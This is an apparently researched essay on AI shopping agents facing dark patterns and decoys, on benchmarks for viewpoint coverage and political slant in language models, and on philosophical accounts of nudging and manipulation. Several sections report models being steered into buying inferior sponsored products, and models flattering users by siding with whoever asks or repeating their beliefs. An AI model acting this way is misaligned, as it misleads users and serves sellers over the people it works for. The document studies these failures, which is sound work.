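| Trust signals | Adds badges and makes ratings more prominent | 96.7% |
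| Scarcity and popularity | Shows low-stock or high-demand notices | 98.3% |
| All eight | Combines everything above | 51.7% |

Friction, trust signals and scarcity notices together caused only six failures, too few to rank them or to be sure that each one matters. The separate drops add up to 105 points, but the drop with all eight tactics together is only 48, so the tactics mostly exploit the same weaknesses.

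Sponsored placement can determine which products an agent considers, though it is not a decoy, because the marketplace sells the same products with or without it. In a separate test, the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored place near the top. Agents opened its page in all 60 attempts, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from none. Most had already been finding the product and rejecting it, so the new position did more than help them find it.

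In a larger marketplace, with 2,112 products on 88 pages, placement had the same effect as omission. GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of attempts on the plain site, but in none of 50 attempts with the tactics. In all 50, it stopped on the first page, which showed 24 products but not the best one. These agents bought a product rather than making a shortlist, but a shortlist drawn from that page would also have left out the best product.

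The order in which the user listed requirements also affected which product the agents bought. When a user asked for two things, such as low weight and long battery life, the agents usually bought the product that was best on the first requirement, among those they had seen. They did so in 45 of 50 attempts with one order and 41 of 50 with the other, although the user never said which requirement mattered more.

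Newer models did better. At low effort on the retail site with all eight tactics, GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 did in 11.7% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7%. The researchers also built software that makes the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and gives it a tool for checking its decision before buying. In the larger marketplace, this software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 0% to 80%, while putting similar advice in the prompt raised it only to 13.3%.

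### Does explicit comparison protect a model?

A model that writes out a comparison should easily be able to discount a decoy. It can identify that B dominates D, eliminate D and compare A with B alone. If it has the value the user places on an hour of battery life, it can also calculate that A and B are equally good, regardless of the other options.

Some explicit comparisons work differently. Suppose the model has no figure for what an hour is worth, so it scores each laptop on each attribute, from 0 for the worst on the list to 1 for the best, and adds up the scores.

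| Laptop | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| B | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.14 + 1 = 1.14 |
| D | – | 0 + 0.83 = 0.83 |

D makes B win because B no longer has the worst price. The decoy has changed the model's choice even though the arithmetic is correct. Counting how many comparisons each laptop wins has the same flaw, as the earlier tally showed. Models also mostly read specifications and prices, and decoys work best on people when products are described in numbers.

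The experiments don't yet show which kind of comparison models make. Buchanan and Foster required an immediate one-word answer, so the models couldn't write anything out first. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025), whose eight bias tests include a decoy task, likewise told models to answer with only a letter. Of the recent studies, only the one on digital twins compared the twins with people on ordinary product decoys, and it found that the twins resisted them. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here added a dominated product to the listings that a shopping agent searches.

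The evidence on reasoning is mixed. With all eight tactics on the retail site, more reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 51.7% to 90.0%, but it didn't make the Qwen models less sensitive to the reason for a purchase. The tasks may explain the difference. The retail task had one right answer, which an agent could find by looking further and checking prices. Sun and colleagues' models had to decide how much quality was worth, which they couldn't settle by checking further.

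A decoy is more like the second problem, because it matters most when A and B are nearly tied. Even if a model reasons at length and correctly rejects D, it still has to decide how much an hour of battery life is worth. If the user hasn't said, D's presence on the list may influence that decision.

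## How are slant and missing viewpoints measured?

An auditor can check whether a shopping assistant left out laptop E by looking at what the shops sell. Political and moral questions have no such catalogue, so someone has to list the views an assistant could have included, called the *reference set*, before anyone can say that it left one out.

### Coverage and validity

Suppose a resident asks an assistant what people think about a planned congestion charge. A survey has found five views in the city:

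1. Charge every driver.
2. Charge drivers, but exempt people who live in the centre.
3. Charge nobody, because poorer commuters would suffer most.
4. Improve the buses before charging anyone.
5. Close the centre to cars altogether.

The assistant lists the first three and adds one of its own, that drivers should be able to pay through volunteer work. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, define two scores for such a list:

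coverage = reference views on the list / all reference views = 3/5

validity = reference views on the list / all views on the list = 3/4

An assistant can easily raise one score at the expense of the other. If it lists only the first view, it gets 100% for validity but 20% for coverage. If it lists twenty views, including all five from the survey, it gets 100% for coverage but 25% for validity, and the resident can't tell which fifteen nobody holds. The auditor also has to merge duplicates. If the assistant had stated the first view twice in different words and the auditor counted both, validity would rise to 4/5 without any improvement in the list.

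Low validity isn't always a fault. Nobody in the survey suggested volunteer work, but it might be a good idea that hadn't occurred to anyone. Some people in the experiment with AI avatars came to prefer a path that wasn't on their own list. Validity matters more when a user asks what people think than when they ask for ideas.

Both scores depend on who defines the reference set, so coverage can change even when the assistant's list stays the same. If the researchers decide that the two views the assistant missed are too unusual to include, coverage rises from 60% to 100%. If they split the fourth view into more frequent buses, cheaper fares and new routes, coverage falls to 3/7, or 43%.

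For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to record who proposed each view, who judged it defensible and how they handled disagreements. The proposers matter as much as the judges because, if the candidate views all come from AI models, even a very diverse panel of judges can't reveal a view that the models never produce.

### OvertonBench

In politics, the Overton window is the range of policies that the public considers acceptable. In research on language models, the term means the set of reasonable answers to a contested question. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much of that set a model's answer includes. They adopt a definition that counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.

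Their benchmark, OvertonBench, uses two formulas:

coverage of one answer = views represented / views in the window

OvertonScore = average coverage over all questions

Coverage gives every view equal weight, however few people hold it. A weighted variant replaces coverage with the share of participants whose view the answer represents.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. They used 60 questions, 15 of them political and the rest on subjects such as religion, parenting and work. Each participant answered three questions in their own words, read eight models' answers to each, and rated how well each model's answer represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Participants then voted on at least ten statements written by others in the study.

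An algorithm grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counts as one view. An answer covers a view if that group rates it at least 4 on average. The participants' votes and ratings, rather than an AI model, therefore determine which opinions belong together and whether an answer represents them. The groups' views overlap, though, as people approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

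For a question about gun policy, the algorithm found six views. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them. About 61% of participants held the first, that stricter laws would reduce violence, and about 5% held the second, that some regulation is acceptable but people have a right to own guns. The model's coverage was therefore 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six views.

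The two measures can differ a lot in either direction:

| Question and model | Views covered | Share of participants who held them |
|---|---|---|
| Gun policy, o4-mini | 2 of 6 | 66% |
| Gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 13 | 82% |
| Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 of 8 | 7% |
| Universal basic income, o4-mini | 1 of 6 | 2% |

In the third row, Claude scores fairly well on the unweighted measure even though it failed to represent 93% of participants. The last row shows that a "view" can belong to a single person, since only about 60 people answered each question and 2% of them is one person. The unweighted score counts that person's opinion as much as one that most participants share.

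### What a score of 0.39 means

The table shows the average results, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, beside two reference points.

| | OvertonScore | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Covers one view per question | 0.169 | 0.524 (if it is the largest) |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best model, DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| All eight models pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |

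The pooled row counts a view as covered if any of the eight models' answers represented it. The pooled score is 0.687, so a user who read all eight answers would still miss almost a third of the views. A single answer of normal length may not be able to reach that score, since it combines the coverage of eight answers.

The models look worse in the weighted column, where seven of the eight scored below 0.524, the score for an answer that represents only the most common view on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view often disagree about whether an answer represents it, which makes it hard for an answer to average 4 out of 5 in a large group.

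A low OvertonBench score doesn't necessarily mean that the model left a view out. The benchmark measures whether people feel represented, and they may not if the answer mentions their view in only half a sentence or in words they wouldn't use. A developer whose model scores 0.39 still has to read the answers to find out what is missing. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) similarly notes that existing studies of coverage don't discuss which topics the models leave out.

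The rankings are less reliable than the averages. Only Gemma 3-27B differed significantly from the average model on the unweighted measure. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues lowered the threshold from 4 to values between 3.6 and 3.9, about 5 of the 28 pairs of models typically switched order. The choice of questions affected the rankings even more. On the political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last, but on the other questions DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last. o4-mini also ranked first in an earlier version of the study, which had 100 participants and 30 questions.

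### An automated judge and newer models

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so the team also tested an automated judge on the political questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted a participant's rating of one answer from their statement and their ratings of seven other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the participant's seven other ratings.

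Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and human ratings, where 1 would mean an identical order. But they calculated it by replacing the human ratings of one model at a time with the judge's and keeping the human ratings of the other seven, which makes agreement easier. Comparing the judge's scores for all eight models with the human scores gives a rank correlation of only about 0.26. Most of the disagreement concerns Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68.

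The newest scores come from this judge and cover only the 15 political questions. Grok-4 got 0.348 and GPT-5.1 got 0.327, both slightly below o4-mini's 0.362. Gemini 3 Pro, the judge's own successor, came last of eleven models with 0.188, so the judge didn't favour it. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the project's website still listed only the original eight in June 2026, so the scores are better evidence about the method than about the assistants people use now.

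The judge also can't extend the benchmark to new questions by itself. It needs participants' statements and some of their ratings, so each new topic would require a new survey.

### Crowd discussions

In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) build their reference sets from about 1,200 discussions in three Reddit communities on economics, politics and personal conflicts. Their method, PluralEval, splits comments into single opinions, groups similar ones and summarises each group as a view. They then use an AI model to identify which of these views an answer expresses.

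They also found that coverage falls when the user reveals a belief. If a resident tells the assistant that the congestion charge is unfair and then asks what people think, the answer will probably include fewer views than if they had only asked the question. An audit that uses only neutral questions would miss this drop and overstate the range of views many users see.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes the general point that a model can express many views across its users while telling each of them what they already believe. Suppose 50 supporters and 50 opponents of the charge ask about it, and the assistant gives each only their own side. An auditor who pooled the 100 answers would find both sides, although no resident saw more than one.

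Forums provide opinions that nobody wrote for a test, but Reddit's users are disproportionately male and don't represent the general public. The matching is also imperfect. Mundada and colleagues checked 100 pairs and found that the AI judge agreed with people 80% of the time. It mostly erred by accepting answers that were on the same topic but made a slightly different point. They argue that comparisons between models still hold because the judge is lenient with all of them, but this is true only if it is equally lenient, and a model that writes vaguer answers might benefit more.

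One peer reviewer also pointed out that the researchers counted views across several answers to the same question, whereas a user normally reads one. Another wanted evidence that people perceive answers with higher scores as more diverse. Mundada and colleagues replied that a person would need to know all the views in a discussion to judge this, which is hard to arrange. OvertonBench, in which each person is asked only about their own view, avoids this difficulty.

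### Comments on regulations

US federal agencies normally publish a draft of a proposed regulation and invite public comments. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments in *DOCKET*. They asked language models how 558 proposed rules should change and compared the models' claims with 43,371 claims from commenters. An AI judge decided which claims matched.

| Model | Validity: model's claims that people also made | Coverage: people's claims that the model also made |
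|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5 with seven personas | 20.3% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with seven personas | 32.5% | 45.6% |

In the rows with personas, the model wrote separately as seven kinds of commenter, such as a labour union or an industry group, and the researchers pooled the results. GPT-5's coverage rose by almost 23 points, mainly because it wrote several times as many claims. About four fifths of those claims still matched nothing a person had said, so an agency that wanted to know what the public thinks would have to read far more text to find the extra views.

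Most of the unmatched claims concerned a topic that some commenter had raised but made a point that no commenter had made. Across the models, these accounted for between 55% and 63% of all claims. A few of them may be good suggestions. Spangher and colleagues compare the models with what people wrote and don't claim that the people were right.

The models' claims were also much milder than people's. Of GPT-5-mini's claims, 5.1% opposed a proposed rule outright and 85.9% recommended modifying it, compared with 30.4% and 43.8% of human claims. Someone who used the model to draft a list of responses would see many ways to adjust the rule and few reasons to reject it.

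This reference set is more detailed than a survey of the general public, and its comments come from people who cared enough to write. But some people affected by a rule don't have the time or the lawyers to comment on it, so a model could cover every comment and still miss their views.

### Collections of arguments

*PERSPECTRA* (2026) takes arguments from Kialo, a debate website where users arrange arguments for and against a claim, and rewrites them in the more natural style of Reddit. The collection contains 3,810 arguments for 762 positions on 100 controversial topics, with five versions of each position.

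The versions can be used to test whether a model can distinguish two different views from two wordings of the same view. Models often can't do this. They overestimate the number of viewpoints and misread concessions, such as "the charge would cut traffic, but it would hurt poorer commuters". An automated judge with the same weakness could count the concession as support for the charge or treat a paraphrase as a new view, which is a good reason to check automated coverage scores against human judgments.

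Sorting arguments into for and against can hide a missing viewpoint. If the claim is that the city should introduce a congestion charge, "improve the buses first" has to go under "against", next to the view that drivers should never pay. An answer could then include arguments from both sides without mentioning buses.

A score of 40% on any of these reference sets is hard to interpret without a human comparison, because a single person's answer would also omit most views. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes one solution, used by Majer and colleagues in a study of book reviews, which is to compare model outputs with equally large samples of human reviews.

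### Four ways to measure slant

Coverage means which views appear, while slant means a systematic lean toward one side. The most direct way to measure slant is to ask people. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had people compare pairs of answers to political questions and judge which side the answers favoured. In the resulting Model Slant scores, zero means neutral and negative numbers mean a lean toward the Democrats.

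These scores measure perceived slant, which is what matters for trust, but they depend on the raters. If most raters thought a view was obvious, an answer that took it for granted might seem neutral to them. Raters also can't notice a view that neither answer mentions.

A second method uses *mirrored prompts*, which ask for the same help for opposite sides. An auditor might ask for an essay in favour of the congestion charge and another against it, then compare their length, quality and caveats. Suppose the auditor tries 100 such pairs on different topics. The model helps both sides equally in 80 pairs, favours the left in 14 and favours the right in 6. Then

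slant = 14% − 6% = 8 percentage points toward the left.

If the model had favoured each side in 10 pairs, slant would be zero, but it would still have treated a fifth of the pairs unequally. Auditors should therefore report the number of unequal pairs as well as their direction. They should also send each prompt several times, since answers vary, and report the refusal rate, since a model that refused all 200 requests would look balanced.

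A consistency test changes who is asking and keeps the facts the same. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model judges each conflict twice, once as told by each party. If it tells both narrators they did nothing wrong, it is siding with whoever is asking. The test covers personal conflicts. An auditor could adapt it to politics by having a driver and a cyclist describe the same plan, but this would detect flattery rather than a lean to the left or right.

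The fourth method tests which positions a model will argue. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) call the range of views that a model will express or refuse its Political Overton Window. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), their work treats the width of this range as separate from the model's average position. Two models could both be centrist on average even if one will write a speech for almost any party and the other only for moderates.

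Researchers can also use a reference set to detect slant if they know who holds each view. Spangher and colleagues calculated how often a model and a real commenter agreed when both addressed the same point. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with government commenters 47% of the time and with labour unions 26%. GPT-5's rates were closer together, at 68% for industry and 61% for unions. These percentages cover only the matched points, so they don't show how much of everything the unions wanted was accepted by a model. Other people also tended to disagree with the unions, so part of the gap may reflect how popular the unions' positions are.

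### Developers' own evaluations

Anthropic and OpenAI published political-bias tests in late 2025. In *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics. A grader compared the two answers in each pair for depth, quality and willingness to help, and checked for refusals and acknowledgement of opposing views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides evenly in 94% of pairs but acknowledged opposing views in only 28% of answers.

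A model passes the test of even treatment if it writes equally good one-sided essays for both sides. A user who asked for a one-sided essay may be happy with it, but most users send only one of the two prompts, so they see only one side.

In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI tested its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Its grader scored answers for five kinds of bias, including personal political opinions and coverage that favours one side. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias.

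That last figure seems small partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of answers were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of political answers.

Both companies chose the topics and the definition of bias for their own evaluations, and each used one of its own models as the main grader. A grader that shares the tested model's assumptions could overlook slants and missing views in that model's answers. Anthropic reduced this problem by releasing its test so that others could run it, and in its own results Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored slightly higher than Claude. Still, neither evaluation compared answers with a reference set of views from the public.

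### When two balanced sides hide a third

Suppose an assistant answers the resident's question about the congestion charge with 100 words for charging every driver and 100 words against charging anyone. Testing with mirrored prompts would show no slant, and raters from both camps might be satisfied. But the answer covers only two of the five views, leaving out people who want better buses or a centre without cars.

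An answer can also mention every view and still favour one. For example, the assistant could spend 160 of its 200 words on the first of five views. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found a milder version of this in medical cases with two possible decisions. The models' explanations scored 0.86 for mentioning the values in favour of each decision, but only 0.61 for giving them balanced emphasis. This resembles the book experiment, where chatbots gave unsponsored books flat, minimal descriptions.

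Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage and neutrality across seven models and 15 questions. The correlation was −0.41, so models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted. They suggest that a bland, centrist answer can appear neutral because it omits minority views, while an answer that includes those views may seem biased.

With only seven models, a correlation of −0.41 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to +0.5, so whether developers have to give up some neutrality to get more coverage is still an open question. A better test would be to ask one model for narrower and broader answers to the same questions and have people rate the slant of each. Covering many views is by definition different from giving safe, centrist answers, as the congestion charge shows, but *Coordinates of Capability* cites the correlation as proof of the difference.

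### The false-balance objection

Critics of balance in journalism have long argued that equal treatment can mislead. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that about half of the sampled articles on global warming in leading US newspapers gave roughly equal attention to the views that humans were contributing to it and that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Readers could reasonably have concluded that scientists were evenly split. An assistant that scores well on mirrored prompts or coverage might create the same impression.

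Under the definition of the Overton window that Poole-Dayan and colleagues use, agreement among large parts of the population is enough for a claim to count as reasonable, even when the evidence against it is conclusive. Limiting the window to reasonable answers therefore doesn't exclude all false ones. The researchers' procedure is more permissive still, because it counts any group the algorithm finds as a view, even a group of one.

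Another reply is to use these measures only for questions of value, which evidence can't settle. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried to do this by choosing questions that don't depend on recalling facts. But questions of value are hard to separate from questions of fact. Their list includes whether aliens exist and whether social media harms young people, and evidence bears on both.

The most convincing reply is that covering a view doesn't require giving it equal space or calling it equally plausible. An assistant can report that some residents think a congestion charge wouldn't reduce traffic, say how common that opinion is, and describe what happened in cities that tried one. It can then present the disagreement about fairness without taking a side. Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish describing what people believe from deciding how to act on it.

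OvertonBench may penalise such an answer, though. A resident who is sure that charges never reduce traffic might give it a 2 because it cites evidence against their view, even though it describes that view accurately. A developer who trained a model only to raise its coverage score would have a reason to remove the evidence. To prevent this, the developer would have to score factual accuracy separately and reject any gain in coverage that lowered it.

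## Does choosing from someone else's list preserve agency?

An auditor can use measures of coverage and slant to find what an assistant left out, but not to determine whether the omission wronged the user. That depends on what choice is supposed to protect. Freedom, in a narrow sense, concerns which alternatives a person can choose, while autonomy concerns how far they control their own evaluation of those alternatives. Schubert (2015) uses *agency* more broadly to mean the capacity to constitute oneself as an agent, a lifelong task. People who argue about whether a list preserves "agency" may have any of these in mind.

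Three lists help to separate them. In each case, the user values an hour of battery life at 50 euros.

- **Honest shortlist:** The assistant shows laptops A, B and E with accurate prices and battery lives. It left out twenty others that this user would not have wanted.
- **Decoy list:** E is out of stock everywhere. The composer earns a commission on B, and adds the decoy D to A and B so that B looks better.
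- **Accidental omission:** E is in stock, but its manufacturer forgot to submit the product data, so the assistant shows only A and B.

The accident costs the user 200 euros, while the honest shortlist costs nothing. The decoy costs little or nothing, because it works only on people who are nearly indifferent between A and B.

### The case for the list

The user can compare the laptops on any of these lists, reject them all, ask for something lighter or open another assistant, and nobody punishes them for refusing. This freedom matters a great deal to Thaler and Sunstein, who define a nudge as a feature of the choice architecture that changes behaviour predictably but forbids no option, leaves incentives largely unchanged and takes little effort or money to avoid.

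They also argue that some influence is unavoidable. In *Nudge*, Carolyn runs a city's school cafeterias and learns that the arrangement of the food changes what pupils eat. She has to put the dishes in some order, and even a random order will lead some pupils to take more cake. An assistant is even less able to avoid influencing the choice, since any useful shortlist leaves out most of the laptops on the market.

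A list can also give people alternatives they didn't have. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who are mostly critical of nudges, accept this in their 2010 essay *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (quoted in Collins, 2018, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). An employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan expands employees' choices, and the plan affects their savings mainly because it is a new alternative.

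For *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of Chinese content platforms, all of whom found their feeds repetitive. Nine wanted something different but couldn't say what, and one pointed out that you can't search for a hobby you have never heard of. An empty search box leaves such a person free to ask for anything, but a few good suggestions would be more useful to them.

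### What could be wrong with an honest shortlist?

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Philip Pettit, a philosopher of republican freedom, describes three ways to interfere with someone's choice: removing an option, replacing it (for example, by attaching a penalty to it) or misrepresenting it. The honest shortlist does none of these. But Pettit also holds that people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere, even if that person never uses it, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave.

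If the assistant's operator could remove option E without the user finding out, the user's access to E depends on the operator's goodwill. Comparing the operator to a master is far too strong when the user can quickly open a second assistant. The comparison fits better if every assistant draws on the same product data, because switching assistants then doesn't help.

In *'Hypernudge'* (2017), the legal scholar Karen Yeung argues that choice architecture built on personal data differs from a fixed arrangement such as a cafeteria counter. The system adjusts what each person sees as their behaviour changes, sends data back to the operator and incorporates trends from the whole population. Pupils in a cafeteria can compare notes and a parent can inspect the counter because everyone sees the same one, but a personalised list is harder to check because it may exist for only one user at one moment.

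Even without personalisation, lists can be hard to compare, because an assistant may name different products when someone repeats a request, as ChatGPT did in the September audit. A user who complained that E was missing might find it listed on the next attempt.

Continuous updating can also make the effects of an accidental omission permanent. Suppose an assistant ranks laptops by how many earlier users bought them. Laptop E is missing in the first week, so nobody buys it through the assistant. Its manufacturer then submits the data, but E has no sales and ranks near the bottom, where few users will see it. Its low rank looks like a lack of demand, though it resulted from a clerical error.

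### Does a decoy bypass the user's judgment?

The decoy leaves every option on the list, so the objection to it has to be about autonomy. For Hausman and Welch, autonomy is the extent to which people control their own evaluations and deliberation. They object to influence that pushes people towards a choice without rationally persuading them.

Hausman and Welch imagine a government that could make people brush their teeth more often by flashing an instruction on television too briefly for anyone to notice. They think this might threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts. The driver knows about the penalty and decides to buckle up, whereas the viewer has no chance to consider the message.

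Laptop D is less sinister than that, because the user can see its price and battery life and, with care, rule it out. But B being better than D is no reason to prefer B to A, and whoever composed the list added D hoping the user would treat it as one. An assistant that argued honestly for a longer battery life might sell more of B, but it would give the user an argument to assess.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) emphasize concealment, defining online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The user can see the decoy, D, without being shown why the composer included it, so D fits this definition as long as the user doesn't recognize its purpose.

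Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, suggests a more lenient test: whether a watchful person could in principle unmask the influence. The decoy probably passes, since anyone can compare B and D side by side. Hiding E on purpose would fail, because even close study of A and B wouldn't reveal that a third laptop exists.

Concealment can't be the whole problem if influence works almost as well when it is disclosed. In the book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no clear difference to how many people chose a sponsored book. If manipulation has to be covert, the labels may have turned it into ordinary selling but changed few purchases. Susser and colleagues could accept this and argue that people who know about a sales pitch have a fair chance to discount it.

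Klenk (2021) disagrees, describing manipulation in the subtitle of *(Online) manipulation* as "sometimes hidden, always careless". Careless here means indifferent to whether the influence helps people see their reasons. A labelled sales pitch or a decoy that the user recognises can be careless in this sense.

A more radical reply is that the decoy distorts nothing. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* rejects the idea that errors of reasoning cause choices to vary with context. It argues that this idea presupposes a rational agent inside each person, with true preferences that psychology interferes with. The user who is indifferent between A and B has no preference that D could override. If this is right, we can still object to what the composer was trying to do, but we can't say that the user chose wrongly.

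### Who is wronged by an accidental omission?

The accidental omission causes the largest loss, but several of these theories give little reason to object to it. The user weighs A against B carefully and nobody interferes with their thinking, so Hausman and Welch's concern about deliberation doesn't apply. It wouldn't clearly apply even if the composer had hidden E on purpose. The objection would then be that the user was less free, because they could no longer choose E from the list.

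*Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) helps to explain what is wrong with deliberately leaving out an option. Parmer argues that nudging can be compatible with good reasoning, and that this is itself a reason to worry, because designers can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. Someone who hides E to make B the best laptop left needs the user to reason well, because a careless user might pick A. But when E is missing by accident, the user isn't serving a designer's end.

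The political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, offer a way to criticise omissions that nobody planned. A year earlier, they had argued that power has a second face besides winning open disputes. It consists in keeping decisions to "safe" issues through a community's values, institutions and procedures, so that some grievances never come up. (The agenda setter in the referendum model has a narrower version of this power, the right to make the only proposal.)

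Bachrach and Baratz cite a study of Springdale, a small American town. The school administrators had serious grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed and that the town settled every issue by unanimous vote, so they said nothing, even though no one had decided against them. Bachrach and Baratz suggest that the town's leaders may have kept this bias in place indirectly and even unconsciously.

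A single forgotten data file isn't a bias of this kind. But if small manufacturers are regularly left out because they can't afford staff to maintain product data, the procedure favours large ones, whether or not anyone intends it. The user is also in a different position from the administrators, who knew what they wanted to complain about, because only E's manufacturer is likely to notice that E is missing.

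Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objects that the concept of nondecisions conflates covert control with a general bias in the system. The distinction matters for assigning blame, since only covert control has someone responsible for it. It matters less for finding out which manufacturers reach buyers, because either cause can keep the same ones out.

The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), asks whether people have an adequate range of options. He imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live. The man can decide when to eat and whether to scratch his left ear, but he controls nothing important in his life. Variety also matters more than number, so a hundred identical houses give a buyer less choice than one flat in town and one house in the suburbs.

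This standard applies to a whole life, so leaving one laptop off a list hardly affects whether it is met. The standard works better for the congestion charge. One list might offer charges of 5, 10 and 15 euros, and another a single charge, better buses and a centre closed to cars. Both contain three options, but the first offers only different amounts of one policy.

The table shows how each theory would probably judge the three lists.

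| Test | Honest shortlist | Decoy list | Accidental omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler and Sunstein: can the user easily avoid the influence? | Yes | Yes | Only if they suspect a gap |
| Bachrach and Baratz: does a bias keep something off the agenda? | No | No, though the composer disguises an aim | Only if it is part of a pattern |
| Pettit: does anyone interfere, or have unchecked power to? | Nobody interferes, but the operator may have the power | Yes, if the decoy misrepresents B's appeal | Nobody interferes, but the operator may have the power |
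| Raz: is the range adequate and the choice free of manipulation? | Yes | The range is, but the choice may not be | Yes |
| Hausman and Welch: does the user control their own evaluation? | Yes | Not fully | Yes |
| Susser and colleagues: does someone covertly exploit a weakness? | No | Yes, unless the user sees through it | No |
| Yeung: does the system keep adjusting the options to the person? | Only if it personalises the list | Worse if it tunes the decoy to each user | Updating may entrench the gap |

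### Does it matter whether anyone meant it?

The theories disagree most about whether intention matters. Hausman and Welch say that deliberate shaping imposes one person's will on another even when chance would have distorted the choice just as much. Pettit similarly distinguishes obstacles that come from someone's will from accidental ones, which limit what people can do with their freedom without subjecting them to anyone. On these views, the decoy list is worse than the accidental omission, even though it costs the user far less money. Raz, like Bachrach and Baratz, looks at the situation a person ends up in, so a flaw in the list can matter even if nobody intended it.

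Both approaches are reasonable because they serve different purposes. Intention matters for blame and trust, since a composer who plants a decoy once will probably try something similar again. But for deciding what to fix first, an accident that costs 200 euros deserves more attention than a decoy that sways a few undecided buyers.

AI models make intention harder to find. A model that recommends famous brands because they appear more often in its training text earns no commission, and its developer may not know about the pattern. Klenk's emphasis on carelessness is useful here. The first missing data file may be an accident, but if the developer receives a thousand complaints about missing products and never checks for them, the omission is careless even though the developer still doesn't intend to hide E.

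### Would the user endorse the list once told about it?

Another way to judge a list is to imagine explaining it to the user. "I left out twenty laptops that were heavier and more expensive" should satisfy most people. "I added a bad laptop to make this one look good" probably won't, even if they like the laptop they bought. The user would blame nobody for the missing data file but would want a new list.

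An accidental omission therefore fails the endorsement test, though it would pass a test of intention. This seems right if the question is whether the list served its purpose. People use a shortlist because they expect it to contain the options that matter to them, and they would withdraw their approval if they knew it didn't.

But the test has to specify what people are endorsing. In the book experiment, most people who had kept their book still wanted it once they knew which books were sponsored, but that doesn't mean they approved of how the chatbot sold it. In the study of chatbots with built-in advertisements, people liked the answers but objected to the practice.

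People also may not have stable views to consult. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that calling a choice flawed requires a standard of correctness. If the standard is what the user would prefer after an explanation, whoever writes the explanation can influence the judgment. Asking users about the method reduces this problem, because they can reject decoys without first working out what an hour of battery life is worth.

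### What follows if some influence is unavoidable?

Hausman and Welch agree with Thaler and Sunstein that if nobody can avoid shaping a choice, shaping it must be permissible. But this argument only justifies shaping that can't be avoided. An assistant has to leave out some laptops, but it doesn't have to add D. Nor does the fact that every map leaves things out excuse a motorway company for leaving the free road off its map.

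Thaler and Sunstein don't treat every arrangement as equally good either. Carolyn could arrange the food to benefit the pupils, at random, to raise profits or to favour the suppliers who offer the largest bribes. They want her to benefit the pupils. They argue that because she can't avoid choosing an arrangement, she should choose a good one. A composer who defends a decoy by citing only the first part of that argument leaves out its conclusion.

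The cafeteria is also a poor model for omissions. Carolyn's pupils can walk past the fruit and take the cake, so the arrangement is easy to avoid. The user who isn't shown E has to suspect that something is missing and then search the market to find it. An assistant that leaves out a relevant option without hinting that others exist may therefore fail Thaler and Sunstein's own condition that a nudge be easy and cheap to avoid.

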